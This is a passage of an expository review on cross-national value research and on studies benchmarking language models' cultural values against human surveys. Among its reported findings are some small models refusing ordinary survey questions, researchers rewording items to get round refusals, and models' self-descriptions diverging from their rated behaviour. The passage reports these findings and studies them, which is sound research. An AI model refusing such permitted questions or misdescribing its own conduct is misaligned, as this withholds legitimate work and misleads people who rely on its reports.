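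The more basic problem is that the study compared only one rice farm with one wheat farm. Testing more farmers makes each farm's average more precise, but it cannot show that the crop caused the difference. Local leaders, schools or the wheat farm's poorer soil could have caused it instead.

Because of water shortages, about a third of the rice farmers grow other crops in any given year. The differences between the two farms did not depend on how much rice a farmer had grown that year, which Talhelm and Dong take as evidence that rice farming shapes the whole community. But some other difference between the farms could produce the same result. Studying several more pairs of farms would help to separate these explanations.

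### What sets the more durable findings apart

Cultural differences were clearest when people were free to choose, such as where to look or how much money to offer. They were weaker or less consistent on tasks that measured accuracy or speed. This pattern has at least one exception. In one task in the 11-country study, participants judged which of two figures looked more similar to a third, and the results did not follow the theory either.

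The durable findings also involve people who have lived in different conditions for years. Looking at pictures for a few minutes had no reliable effect in Hong Kong, and students from different backgrounds at American universities performed similarly. The games and the farm study also tested specific conditions, such as reliance on markets or the crop people grow, which vary within both East and West. Researchers can test these explanations in new places without first deciding whether Turkey or Ghana counts as Western.

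However, the durable findings have not all been tested equally strictly. The replication of the three visual tasks, the 11-country study and the Hong Kong experiments were all preregistered, but the virtual-reality study and the farm study were not. The Taiwanese difference is so large that flexible analysis is unlikely to have produced it. Flexible analysis could more easily have produced the small differences between the two farms, especially the one in thinking style.

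## What a country average says about one person

On the two farms in Ningxia, the crop accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation between farmers, so you can't tell much about how someone thinks from knowing that they grow rice. Most countries differ more than two neighbouring farms do, but their averages are still a poor guide to what a particular student, employee or chatbot user values.

### Patterns that exist only between countries

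The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring something about individuals from a pattern in group averages. People commit it when they assign a country's score to someone who lives there. A less obvious form is assuming that two traits that correlate across countries must also correlate across people.

Suppose people in country A rate both personal time and interesting work at 2 out of 5 on average, people in B rate both at 3, and people in C rate both at 4. Across the three countries, the average ratings are perfectly correlated. But suppose that within each country, anyone who rates one a point above the national average rates the other a point below it. The two ratings then add up to 4 for everyone in A, 6 for everyone in B and 8 for everyone in C. A scale that sums them measures how the countries differ, but not how two people in country A differ.

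This is why Hofstede warned against applying his dimensions to individuals. In *Critical issues in the Hofstede and GLOBE national culture models*, Venaik and Brewer (2013) examined his dimensions and those of GLOBE, a later study of managers. They concluded that the items behind each score do not form a valid scale for individuals or organizations. They therefore doubted that the scores are useful to marketers, who need to know what particular customers want.

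Laboratory tasks have the same limitation. Jinkyung Na and colleagues gave people ten measures of social orientation (whether they see themselves as independent or as bound to others) and ten of analytic or holistic thinking. *If you find a correlation at the cultural level, do you also …* (Gonzalez, 2011) summarizes the results, which Gonzalez and the other researchers published in 2010. The measures distinguished between cultures and between social classes, but their correlations with one another across individuals were negligible. Someone who seemed interdependent on one measure was hardly more likely than anyone else to seem interdependent on another.

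Unreliable tasks could produce such low correlations, so the team later tested whether people's results were stable. In *Culture and personality revisited*, Na, Grossmann and colleagues (2020) again found negligible correlations among 233 Americans and 433 Japanese, despite the usual differences between the two countries. They then tested 485 Americans and Canadians twice, a month apart. Each person tended to show the same pattern of high and low results both times, so random error probably doesn't fully explain the low correlations. People evidently have stable habits, but these do not form a single "holistic" or "interdependent" type.

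It may seem odd that tasks can separate two cultures without correlating across individuals. Suppose two countries differ by d = 0.5 on each of ten tasks, and that results on the tasks are unrelated within each country. Adding the ten results multiplies the gap by 10 but the spread only by the square root of 10, so the totals differ by

d = 0.5 × 10 / √10 = 1.6

A researcher could use the totals to guess correctly which of the two countries someone came from about 79 times in 100. But once the researcher knows the country, a person's result on one task doesn't help predict their result on the next.

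Knowing which country people come from does not reliably predict how they will respond to a new task, even on average. In *Cognitive diversity in context*, Carstensen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested children aged 3 to 12 in the United States and China. As expected, the Chinese children more often explained behaviour by the situation. But 76% of them picked the one sticker in a different colour, compared with 61% of the American children. Psychologists usually expect the opposite, because an earlier study had found that Americans preferred the unusual item. Each child chose only one sticker, so this reversal may not replicate. But in an earlier study of adults by members of the same team, only five of twelve tasks showed a robust difference in the predicted direction.

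### How much of the variation lies between countries

Researchers can divide the variation in people's answers into differences between countries and differences among people in the same country. The share between countries is 0% if all countries have the same average and 100% if everyone within each country gives the same answer.

*A New Way to Look at the Data* reports that personality traits and values vary 9 to 15 times as much within countries as between them, so differences between countries account for 6% to 10% of the total variation. Smith and Bond (2019), in *Cultures and Persons*, report the range of this share for Schwartz's values. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture*, analysed 558 studies of Hofstede's original dimensions, and also quote Hofstede's own figure and a reanalysis of his data by Gerhart and Fang.

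| Data | Share of variation between countries |
|---|---|
| IBM survey answers, Hofstede's figure | 4.2% |
| IBM survey answers, Gerhart and Fang's reanalysis | 1–7% |
| Personality traits and values | 6–10% |
| Schwartz's values, depending on the value | 6–26% |
| Sample averages in 558 studies | 16–21% |

The last row is probably too high as an estimate for individuals. Taras and colleagues had only the average of each sample, such as a group of nurses or students, and averaging removes most of the differences between its members. Differences in instruments and survey years lower the figure, because they add variation within countries. Still, the team's conclusion that about 80% of the variation lies within countries probably understates how much people in the same country differ.

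A low share can also mean that people everywhere agree. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, compared three datasets that measured values in different ways, the largest with 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, competence and close relationships. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that people share within a country but not across countries.

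### Whether other groupings do better

Taras and colleagues also sorted their samples by occupation, education, wealth and other characteristics. Seven occupational categories accounted for about half of the variation in power distance, far more than 32 countries and regions did. This fits the idea that people's views of hierarchy depend on their place in it. They suggest that, at least in work values, a lawyer in Manhattan may have more in common with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. They had only sample averages, so they could not compare such individuals directly.

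Their claim that nearly every characteristic is a better grouping than country is less convincing. It depends mostly on the F-statistic, which favours groupings with few categories. For masculinity, occupation accounted for 12.8% of the variation and country for 18.5%, but occupation had the higher F-statistic, 18.3 against 6.2. Occupation accounts for more variation per category, but country still predicts the answers better.

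Several of the best-performing characteristics, such as economic freedom and corruption, are also properties of countries. Sorting samples by economic freedom therefore still sorts people by where they live, with Sweden and Denmark in one group and perhaps Venezuela in another. These results suggest that political and economic conditions explain some national differences, and that the differences may shift when conditions change, but they do not show that a person's country is irrelevant.

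### Two calculations about individuals

Suppose country accounts for 10% of the variation in some value, near the middle of the published figures. Someone who guesses the world average for everyone has a typical error of one standard deviation. Guessing each person's country average instead reduces the typical error to

√(1 − 0.10) = 0.95

of its previous size, an improvement of about 5%. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, the typical error drops from 20 points to 19. With Hofstede's figure of 4.2%, the improvement is only 2%, and even at 20% it is 11%. To halve the error, country would have to account for 75% of the variation. A developer who set a chatbot to the average of each user's country would improve its guesses about individual users just as little.

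The second calculation compares two random people, one from each of two countries whose averages differ by half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). The gap between two such people also averages half a standard deviation. But because both people's scores vary, the standard deviation of this gap is √2, or about 1.41, times that of individual scores. Dividing 0.5 by 1.41 gives 0.35, which on a bell curve means that the person from the higher-scoring country has the higher score about 64% of the time. Guessing from the country averages would therefore be wrong for about 36% of pairs. About 31% of people in the lower-scoring country also score above the other country's average.

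Some gaps are much more informative. Egypt and Ireland differed by d = 2.1 on purity in the MFQ-2 data, so a random Egyptian would score higher than a random Irish person about 93% of the time. Large gaps can occur even when country explains little of the overall variation. In the example with a share of 10%, the countries' averages have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so two countries near opposite ends of the ranking might be 25 points apart, though most pairs are much closer. With a 25-point gap, a random person from the higher-scoring country would outscore a random person from the lower-scoring one about 83% of the time.

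### The case for national scores

A difference between country averages can be a poor guide to how two individuals differ and still decide what happens to a whole country. Suppose 40% of voters in one country support a law, and opinion in another is half a standard deviation more favourable, which puts support there at about 60%. A referendum would fail in the first country and pass in the second, where the law would apply to everyone, including the 40% who opposed it. In the same way, schools, courts and employers can turn a modest difference in average opinion into a large difference in people's surroundings.

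Smith and Bond defend national scores as approximate descriptions of the setting in which people live. They say the scores need not imply that people there agree with one another, and cannot predict how individuals will behave. As evidence that the scores are useful, they cite a meta-analysis that found 87 significant country-level effects for individualism, with an average size of 0.46. The true average is probably lower, because this figure leaves out analyses that found no significant effect.

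Another argument for treating nations as units is that regions of the same country resemble one another. In *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept*, Minkov and Hofstede (2012) used World Values Survey data to cluster 299 regions in 28 countries by their values. Regions of the same country tended to end up together. If borders were culturally meaningless, regions would often have grouped with similar regions abroad. Critics of national culture would have expected such cross-border groups in much of Africa, where colonial governments drew many of the borders. Britain, for example, created Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience.

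The clusters can appear even when individuals differ widely. Suppose only 5% of the variation in a value lies between countries. The standard deviation of national averages is then about 0.22 times that of individual answers. For a region with 200 respondents, the sampling error of the average is only about 0.07 on the same scale. Regional averages can therefore sit close to their national average and form distinct national groups, while people within each region differ almost as much as people worldwide.

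But regions of one country usually also share a translation of the questionnaire and a survey organization. If a translated question sounds milder in one country, answers shift in all its regions, and those regions will cluster even if people there hold the same values as people abroad. Translation is a harder explanation to support when regions cluster by country among countries that share a language, as most of Latin America does.

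*Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept* covers 18,768 people in 60 regions of Russia. The regions differed along a dimension similar to individualism between nations, and it was similarly related to wealth. Differences in translation between countries cannot have caused this pattern. The result supports individualism as a description of groups, but it also means that a single score for Russia hides differences of the same kind as those between nations.

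### Why countries are not independent data points

Most of the evidence that national scores predict anything comes from correlations across countries. The usual significance tests treat countries as independent, but countries copy their neighbours and inherit customs from common ancestors. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem.

Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, give the example of Tonga and Tuvalu, which lie more than 1,500 km apart but have similar languages and customs inherited from the same Polynesian population. If that population happened to have both strong family ties and a certain form of government, both countries may have inherited the combination. Counting them as independent cases would then make one historical coincidence look like repeated evidence that family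 ties shape government.

Whether the countries in a sample are independent can greatly change what counts as a significant result. For example, a correlation of 0.31 across 40 countries is significant only if the countries are independent. If they contain only as much information as 15 independent countries, the correlation has to reach 0.51 to be significant.

Claessens and colleagues estimated how far countries' positions on the Inglehart–Welzel axes follow shared ancestry, which they inferred from how closely the countries' languages are related. Ancestry accounted for roughly half of the variation between countries on the traditional axis and about 80% on the survival axis. Yet among 50 highly cited articles on cultural values, only 8% contained even one analysis that controlled for such links between countries, compared with 42% of articles on economic development.

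They then simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no effect on each other. An ordinary test should wrongly report a relationship about 5% of the time. That rate rose to up to 77% when both variables strongly followed geography, and to 36% when both strongly followed ancestry. Common remedies did not solve the problem. In the geographic simulations, the false positive rate was still 35% when countries were compared only within continents, and above 50% when the test controlled for latitude.

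Models that included the distances between countries, or between their languages, did better. Wolfer and Koplenig, in *Leakage explains the apparent superiority of Bayesian random effect models*, object that this comparison was unfair because Claessens and colleagues used measures of proximity to generate the data and then gave the same measures to the models they recommended. With real countries, nobody knows the true pattern of connections. In their reply, *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, Claessens and colleagues maintain that the usual controls fail whether or not a better method exists. The objection weakens the case for their preferred models but does not make the ordinary tests more reliable.

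Claessens and colleagues reanalysed 12 published correlations. Most became weaker with the new controls, some by up to half, and six were then compatible with no relationship. Four of those six came from research on economic development. Of the six correlations involving cultural values, four remained after controlling for shared ancestry. Twelve correlations are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole literature, and Claessens and colleagues mostly tested simpler versions of the original articles' analyses.

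A correlation that disappears after such controls may still reflect a real influence. If a religion spread among related peoples and changed how they raised their children, controlling for ancestry would remove part of the religion's effect. Researchers therefore need to say how they think a value spread before they decide what to control for. Hofstede's count of more than 400 significant correlations doesn't show which influences are real, because a few shared histories could account for many of the correlations.

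## Benchmarks that compare models with human surveys

Cultural benchmarks compare a model with a whole population, so they can use country averages without guessing what any one person thinks. But building a benchmark involves many choices, and some trivial ones change a model's answers by more than countries typically differ from one another.

### From questionnaire to alignment score

Sukiennik and colleagues published a typical benchmark in April 2025, covering 20 countries and ten models, five American and five Chinese. They made each score in six steps:

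1. They chose a survey, the 24-item VSM.
2. They reworded its items as single sentences with numbered answers. One begins "In choosing an ideal job, having a boss you can respect is", and the options run from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance).
3. They told the model that its role was an average person from, say, Japan, and asked for one number. They repeated this in the main languages of all 20 countries.
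4. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the answers.
5. They put the averages into Hofstede's formulas and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 100.
6. They calculated how far the model's scores were from the country's published scores.

Averaging helps much less here than in a human survey. Sukiennik and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. Three answers to the same prompt are then usually the same whole number, so the model is in effect one respondent. If its answer on job security changes from 2 to 3, its individualism score moves by 35 points before rescaling, whereas one person's changed answer hardly moves a country's score.

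Rescaling can push countries' scores closer together. With answers from 1 to 5, the individualism formula gives scores from −280 to 280 before the constant is added. If researchers compress that whole range into 0–100, a 66-point gap, like the published one between the United States and Saudi Arabia, shrinks to 12 points, and most plausible answers give scores near 50. The models' scores for all 20 countries did lie close together, near the middle of almost every dimension. Sukiennik and colleagues concluded that models drift towards a moderate "global average" culture, but the rescaling may have produced part of the effect.

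The published scores are also a doubtful standard for judging models. Gerlach and Eriksson found that people's answers to the individualism items hardly reproduce these scores, so a model that imitated people perfectly would fail the benchmark for many countries. For countries missing from Hofstede's website, Sukiennik and colleagues used scores from The Culture Factor, so they may have mixed the old individualism scores with Minkov's newer ones.

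Because the models' scores varied so little, the country they matched best was India, whose published scores happen to lie near the global average. To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues ranked countries by a deviation ratio:

deviation ratio = distance from the country's published scores to the global average / distance from the country's published scores to the model's scores

The ratio is the distance between a country's published scores and the global average, divided by the model's error. If the scores are 20 points from the average and the model misses them by 10, the ratio is 2. A model that always gave the global average would have a ratio of 1. The United States had a ratio of 1.99, far above Germany (1.13), Japan (1.03), India (1.02) and Spain (1.02). The other 15 countries, from the Philippines (0.98) to Bangladesh (0.59), were below 1, which means that the global average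 was closer to their published scores than the models' answers typically were.

The Chinese models also matched the American scores better than they matched the Chinese scores. Sukiennik and colleagues conclude that there is "no reason for concern" about Chinese models imposing misaligned values on users, but a questionnaire that is largely about work cannot establish this.

### The resemblance to WEIRD populations

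The best-known finding from such comparisons comes from *Which Humans?* (2023), in which Atari and colleagues compared models' responses on psychological measures with data from many countries. The models were outliers, and they most resembled people in WEIRD societies. In 2024, Tao and colleagues found that five GPT models fell near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, and attributed this to the models' training text.

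Both results are about early models and are now of historical interest. They also left open whether the resemblance came from the models themselves or from how researchers questioned them.

### Changing the format instead of the culture

Khan and colleagues studied that question using five leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

One study used 180 opinion questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research, each with four answer options and data from 15 countries. It changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or by asking for the full text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, or about a third of one step on the four-point scale. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than that.

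Format affects people's answers too, though Khan and colleagues did not measure how much it would have shifted human answers to these questions. But a survey organization tries to use the same format in every country, so most of the effect cancels out when it compares countries, though not when researchers compare people who answered in one format with a model that answered in another.

Khan and colleagues then looked for cultural preferences in a hiring task. They had GPT-4o rewrite 100 cover letters for each of Hofstede's dimensions in two opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, while keeping content and length the same. The five models rated the letters under varying conditions. The table shows how far each change moved the ratings, on a normalized scale, for the least and most affected dimensions.

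| What changed | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | 0.025 (power distance) | 0.168 (indulgence) |
| Four, five or six answer options | 0.031 (masculinity) | 0.088 (indulgence) |
| Role of hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 (indulgence) | 0.367 (long-term orientation) |
| Giving reasons before the rating or not | 0.015 (power distance) | 0.770 (long-term orientation) |

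The effect of roles is the least troubling. A hiring manager has more reason than an applicant to care about long-term plans, though Khan and colleagues assume that the two should judge a letter alike. The effect of giving reasons is more troubling, because an auditor who asks a model for quick ratings could reach a different conclusion about its values from one who asks it to explain itself first.

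Khan and colleagues tested whether a few dimensions are enough to describe a culture. They sorted 65 countries into clusters using all six Hofstede dimensions, then using every smaller set of dimensions, and measured how well each new grouping matched the original. They did this for human scores and for scores from models role-playing each country. With one or two dimensions, the groupings agreed barely better than chance. With most of the dimensions, agreement rose above 0.8, where 1 is perfect, but much of that rise is automatic because the two groupings then use nearly the same data.

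The human scores had the same weakness as the models' scores, so the result partly reflects Hofstede's framework. Whatever the cause, a model that matches Japan on individualism may not match it on anything else.

### How far steered models were from people

Khan and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards each of the 15 countries, first with a written instruction and then with an automatically optimized prompt that included example answers. They treated each full set of answers as a point in space and measured the distances between points. With the instruction, the models were on average 6.14 times as far from the human populations as those populations were from one another, and with the optimized prompt they were 1.94 times as far. Even the best model had ratios of 5.66 and 1.38.

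On this evidence, survey answers from Brazil would be a better stand-in for Turkish opinion than a model told to answer as a Turk. But the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage if, as seems likely, the human data points are national averages. Averaging smooths out individual differences, so countries lie close together, while a model gives one answer per question. If country averages have a standard deviation of 0.114, two countries typically differ by about 0.16 on a question (0.114 × √2). If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is plausible for four options, a real person typically differs from their own country's average by 0.3. That person's ratio would be about 1.9 (0.3 / 0.16), so with the optimized prompt the models were about as far from a population as one of its own members.

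The ratio of 6.14 is more puzzling. Multiplied by 0.16, it gives nearly 1, the full length of the scale, and no ordinary set of opinions is that far from every country's average. Some of the models may have misused the answer scale under the plain instruction. The example answers in the optimized prompt would have helped correct that, which could explain why the ratio fell so much.

### The neutral option

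Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than those in others. They had the model choose between outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people in one country or a certain number in another. Khan and colleagues had it compare the same 11 countries in pairs, using two scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again appeared to rank the countries. On a five-point scale with the option "No preference", it chose that option every time, so all 11 countries scored 0.50.

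Khan and colleagues argue that the forced choice largely produced the ranking, and they are right that any report of it should mention the format. But the neutral answers do not prove that the model is unbiased. A recruiter who denies preferring either of two candidates may still pick the same kind of candidate whenever there is only one job. If a model had to decide which of two towns gets the only ambulance, the forced choices might predict its decision better than the neutral answers would.

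Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they ran only a limited set of experiments, and they do not consider cultural benchmarks fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers preregister their evaluations and try to disprove their own results before publishing them.

### Noise and signal on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad measured the instability question by question in August 2026. They put the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to 12 models. To measure seed noise, they repeated one prompt ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. To measure prompt noise, they used 30 versions of the instructions, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. Their ratio for each model and question is

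noise-to-signal ratio = (seed noise + prompt noise) / signal

All three terms are standard deviations. The signal is the spread of the 12 models' average answers to the question. Nguyen and Ahmad treat a ratio above 1 as a failure, because the noise is then larger than the differences the test is supposed to detect. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%) and reached 5.56 in the worst case.

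The failure rate depends on how the noises are combined. Suppose seed noise is 0.3, prompt noise is 0.6 and the signal is 0.8. Adding the noises gives (0.3 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 1.13, a failure. But if the two kinds of noise are independent, as they should roughly be, their combined standard deviation is the root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.3² + 0.6²) / 0.8 = 0.67 / 0.8 = 0.84

Nguyen and Ahmad's additive form is the less cautious choice for showing that a test fails, because it makes failure easier to declare. They call it conservative because it gives an upper bound on the noise. It can inflate the ratio by up to 41%. For GPT-4o it probably also counts some noise twice, because that model's answers to the 30 prompts already included random variation. The median ratio was 0.87, so many cases lie near the threshold, and the 42% figure would probably be lower with the other formula.

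The signal also measures differences between the models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave almost the same answer to a question, the signal would be close to zero and even tiny noise would count as failure. Adding one model with very different answers would raise the signal and let the others pass. The ratio therefore shows whether researchers can tell these models apart with a single prompt. To find out whether a model is closer to Denmark than to Poland, they would have to compare the noise with the gap between the two countries.

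The positions on the map give more direct evidence of instability. Mistral-7B moved 2.4 map units when only the tone changed, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its original one in 25 of 29 rewordings of the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable. Larger models were not always more stable, since GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed on two.

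Some models could not be placed because they refused to answer certain questions. Llama 3.1-8B refused those on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt, and AceGPT-7B, a model designed for Arabic, refused the one on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that the questions that best separate cultures are also the ones that safety training teaches models to avoid. Rewording a question to get round a refusal can make it noisier. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about the "role" of God instead of God's importance, the question became the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. The ratio fell to 0.95 with the survey's own wording.

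Despite this noise, the Western clustering reappeared. Under neutral prompts, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including three versions of the Chinese model Qwen2.5, were in the self-expression half of the map. Their average position was only 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues reported for GPT models. So the general direction is robust even though a model's exact coordinates vary.

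The Chinese models' position counts against the idea that models simply take on the culture of their training text. But Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, and they suggest that this may partly explain the clustering. They have not shown that the clustering would persist if the questions were in Chinese or Arabic.

### Stable rankings and shifting scores

Didenko and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in September 2026 with GYROval, a benchmark based on the value indices that succeeded the map's two axes. Instead of survey questions, they gave 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Russian models, 224 short scenarios in which both options are defensible. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it picks the emancipative or secular option.

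Absolute scores depended heavily on the model's role. On average, models picked the emancipative or secular option 80% of the time when they judged someone else's behaviour, but only 57% of the time when they acted for a user. Topic mattered almost as much, as models picked these options 76% of the time on family matters and 55% on scientific ones. Role affected some models far more than others. On the emancipative axis, DeepSeek V3.2's scores varied by 7 percentage points between roles, and GigaChat 2 Max's by 46.

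The ranking of the models was more stable. The table gives the average correlation between the rankings that Didenko and colleagues obtained under different conditions.

| What changed | Emancipative axis | Secular axis |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Topic | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Language (English or Russian) | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Temperature | 0.97 | 0.99 |

All of these are better than chance. Each role and topic had its own scenarios, so even a perfectly stable set of models would not have reached 1. For roles, the ceiling was about 0.80 on the emancipative axis and 0.56 on the secular one. But the ranking was much more stable at the ends than in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role on both axes, while T-Lite, a Russian model, moved from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis when its role changed.

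These results are compatible with those of Nguyen and Ahmad. GYROval averages a model's choices over dozens of scenarios, which cancels much of the noise that dominates answers to a single question. Didenko and colleagues also used only one prompt template, so they never tested the changes of tone that shifted models' positions on the map. They did not give the scenarios to people, so GYROval can rank models but cannot show which countries they are closest to.

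The fixed order of the answer options could also have made the rankings look more stable than they are. The emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it, so a model that tends to pick the second option would score high in every role, topic and language. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but they no longer have its details.

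### Agreement with opposite statements

Such habits are common in models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also completed. About half the items for each trait are reverse-coded. For example, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the neuroticism score, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it.

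Meyer and colleagues used this to separate the trait from the habit. Forward and reversed stand for a respondent's average answers to the two kinds of item:

trait = midpoint + (forward − reversed) / 2

bias = (forward + reversed) / 2 − midpoint

On a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, a person who averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reversed ones has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. A questionnaire without reversed items would give both a neuroticism score of 4.

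The two averages were negatively correlated among people, from −0.69 to −0.82 for the five traits, but positively correlated among models, from 0.61 to 0.81. A model that agreed more than others with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool". Meyer and colleagues calculated that response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people.

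Those percentages describe differences between models, so they do not mean that 85% of any one model's answer is bias. Bias would also account for a large share of the differences if all the models had nearly the same personality. Either way, a ranking of models on such a questionnaire mostly reflects their answering habits.

Cronbach's alpha, the usual check on a scale's reliability, does not detect the problem when all or nearly all the items point the same way. Meyer and colleagues gave models 29 scales and tasks, and alpha on scales of this kind was 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally indicate excellent reliability. On balanced scales, the items hardly correlated and alpha became negative. Tasks with choices instead of ratings had the same problem, because some models favoured an option for its label or position.

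The study covered personality and attitudes to risk, so its percentages may not apply to cultural values. A uniform tendency to give high or low numbers distorts some cultural questionnaires more than others. The VSM cancels this tendency because it calculates scores from the differences between answers. The MFQ-2 does not subtract answers, so a model that agrees with everything would score high on all six moral foundations.

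### Structure that disappears

A scale that works in people should also separate the same traits in a model's answers. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects ranging from values to empathy and well-being. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the models' scores, and 32 of the 45 scores correlated with it at more than 0.5.

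To interpret this dimension, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students rate about 300 items without seeing the models' answers. Models at one end agreed more with items that describe an inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations, while models at the other end agreed more with socially desirable items. The students' ratings explained only 22% of the differences between items, but they suggest that two models may differ on an empathy scale because of how far their training lets them claim to feel anything. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro were far apart on the dimension, so it does not simply reflect which company made a model.

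Models can also fail to reproduce the structure of human answers when they play specific people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer the same questionnaires those employees had answered. On a scale of work engagement, ten models reproduced the human grouping of items no better than chance. The models also used less of the answer scale, with a typical spread of 0.79 points within one respondent's answers compared with 1.19 for people.

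Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined six measures of similarity to the human data into one score. The best model scored 0.81. A simple statistical formula fitted to other employees' answers, without a language model, scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same people scored 0.89. The models got the direction of most relationships right, such as which attitudes go with better performance at work. That may be enough for a pilot study, but not for replacing a survey.

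In a more favourable result, cited by Didenko and colleagues, Rozen and colleagues recovered Schwartz's circle of values from models' answers under certain prompts. This shows that models can reproduce the pattern in their answers, but not that their behaviour follows it, since they may have learned from text which values go together.

### What models answer and what they do

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this with Schwartz's values in eight open models. They used 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking, and these ratings linked many of the replies to particular values. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply, then used these likelihoods to rank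 the ten values for each model.

Two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire gave similar rankings of a model's values, with an average correlation of 0.74. The questionnaires correlated only about 0.3 with the replies the model was likely to give. Among people, the questionnaire predicted which replies they identified with, so the two methods are related. However, the replies were fixed in advance, and a model might express its values differently in its own words.

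Song and colleagues suspect that models detect what a questionnaire measures. When asked whether an item measured a given value, the models had an accuracy score of about 0.7 for questionnaire items, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.09 for the replies. When the researchers rewrote the items to be less obvious, answers to items on the same trait became clearly less consistent for personality and somewhat less consistent for values. A model may therefore appear to have coherent values partly because it can identify which answers belong together.

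Telling the models to answer as someone of a certain age, sex, education or political leaning produced the same split between questionnaire answers and likely replies. The questionnaire answers shifted in roughly the directions that European survey data would predict, with an average similarity of 0.60 on the longer questionnaire, where 1 is a perfect match. The likely replies did not shift in those directions (similarity of −0.03). The role-play would therefore have seemed successful in a benchmark that used only questionnaires.

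Questionnaires written for humans may measure the wrong things in models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this possibility with 300 statements about what models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The 25 models' answers formed five factors, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. Contreras then collected 2,500 free-form responses from the same models, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five traits.

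The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings. The correlation was higher for wordiness (0.40) and negative for caution (−0.14), the trait people rated most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. With 25 models, the estimate for any single trait is imprecise, but the average is precise enough to rule out a moderate overall link. Borrowed human vocabulary alone therefore does not explain the gap between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings.

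Contreras also had other AI models rate the responses. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness to users correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. This comparison was one of several tests and was only just significant (p = 0.04). If the result replicates, researchers who check a cultural questionnaire against AI ratings could find agreement that human raters would not confirm.

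### The age of the models

| Study | Models tested | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Sukiennik and colleagues | 10, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2.5 | 2024 |
| Khan and colleagues | 5, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Around the end of 2024 |
| Song and colleagues | 8 open models, including Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS | 2025 |
| Didenko and colleagues | 20, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 |
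| Nguyen and Ahmad | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 9 small open models | Early 2026 |
| Meyer and colleagues | 46 open and 10 commercial models, including GPT-5.4 | Early 2026 |
| Plisiecki and colleagues | 50, including GPT-5.4-Pro | Early 2026 |
| Contreras | 25, including Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 |

By December 2026, companies had replaced even the newest of these models with much more capable ones. The studies with recent models also included many small or old ones, so their averages describe the leading systems poorly. In Meyer and colleagues' study, the ten commercial models had an average bias of 0.23 across the compared scales, about half that of the open models (0.48). The average human profile had a bias of 0.09. If that trend has continued, today's models may contradict themselves less on reversed items.

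There is less reason to expect the other problems to shrink as models become more capable. In Song and colleagues' study, larger models were better at recognizing what a questionnaire item measures, which could widen the gap between their answers and their behaviour. Refusals may also become more common as companies train more models to avoid contested subjects.

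## Setting a model's behaviour by region

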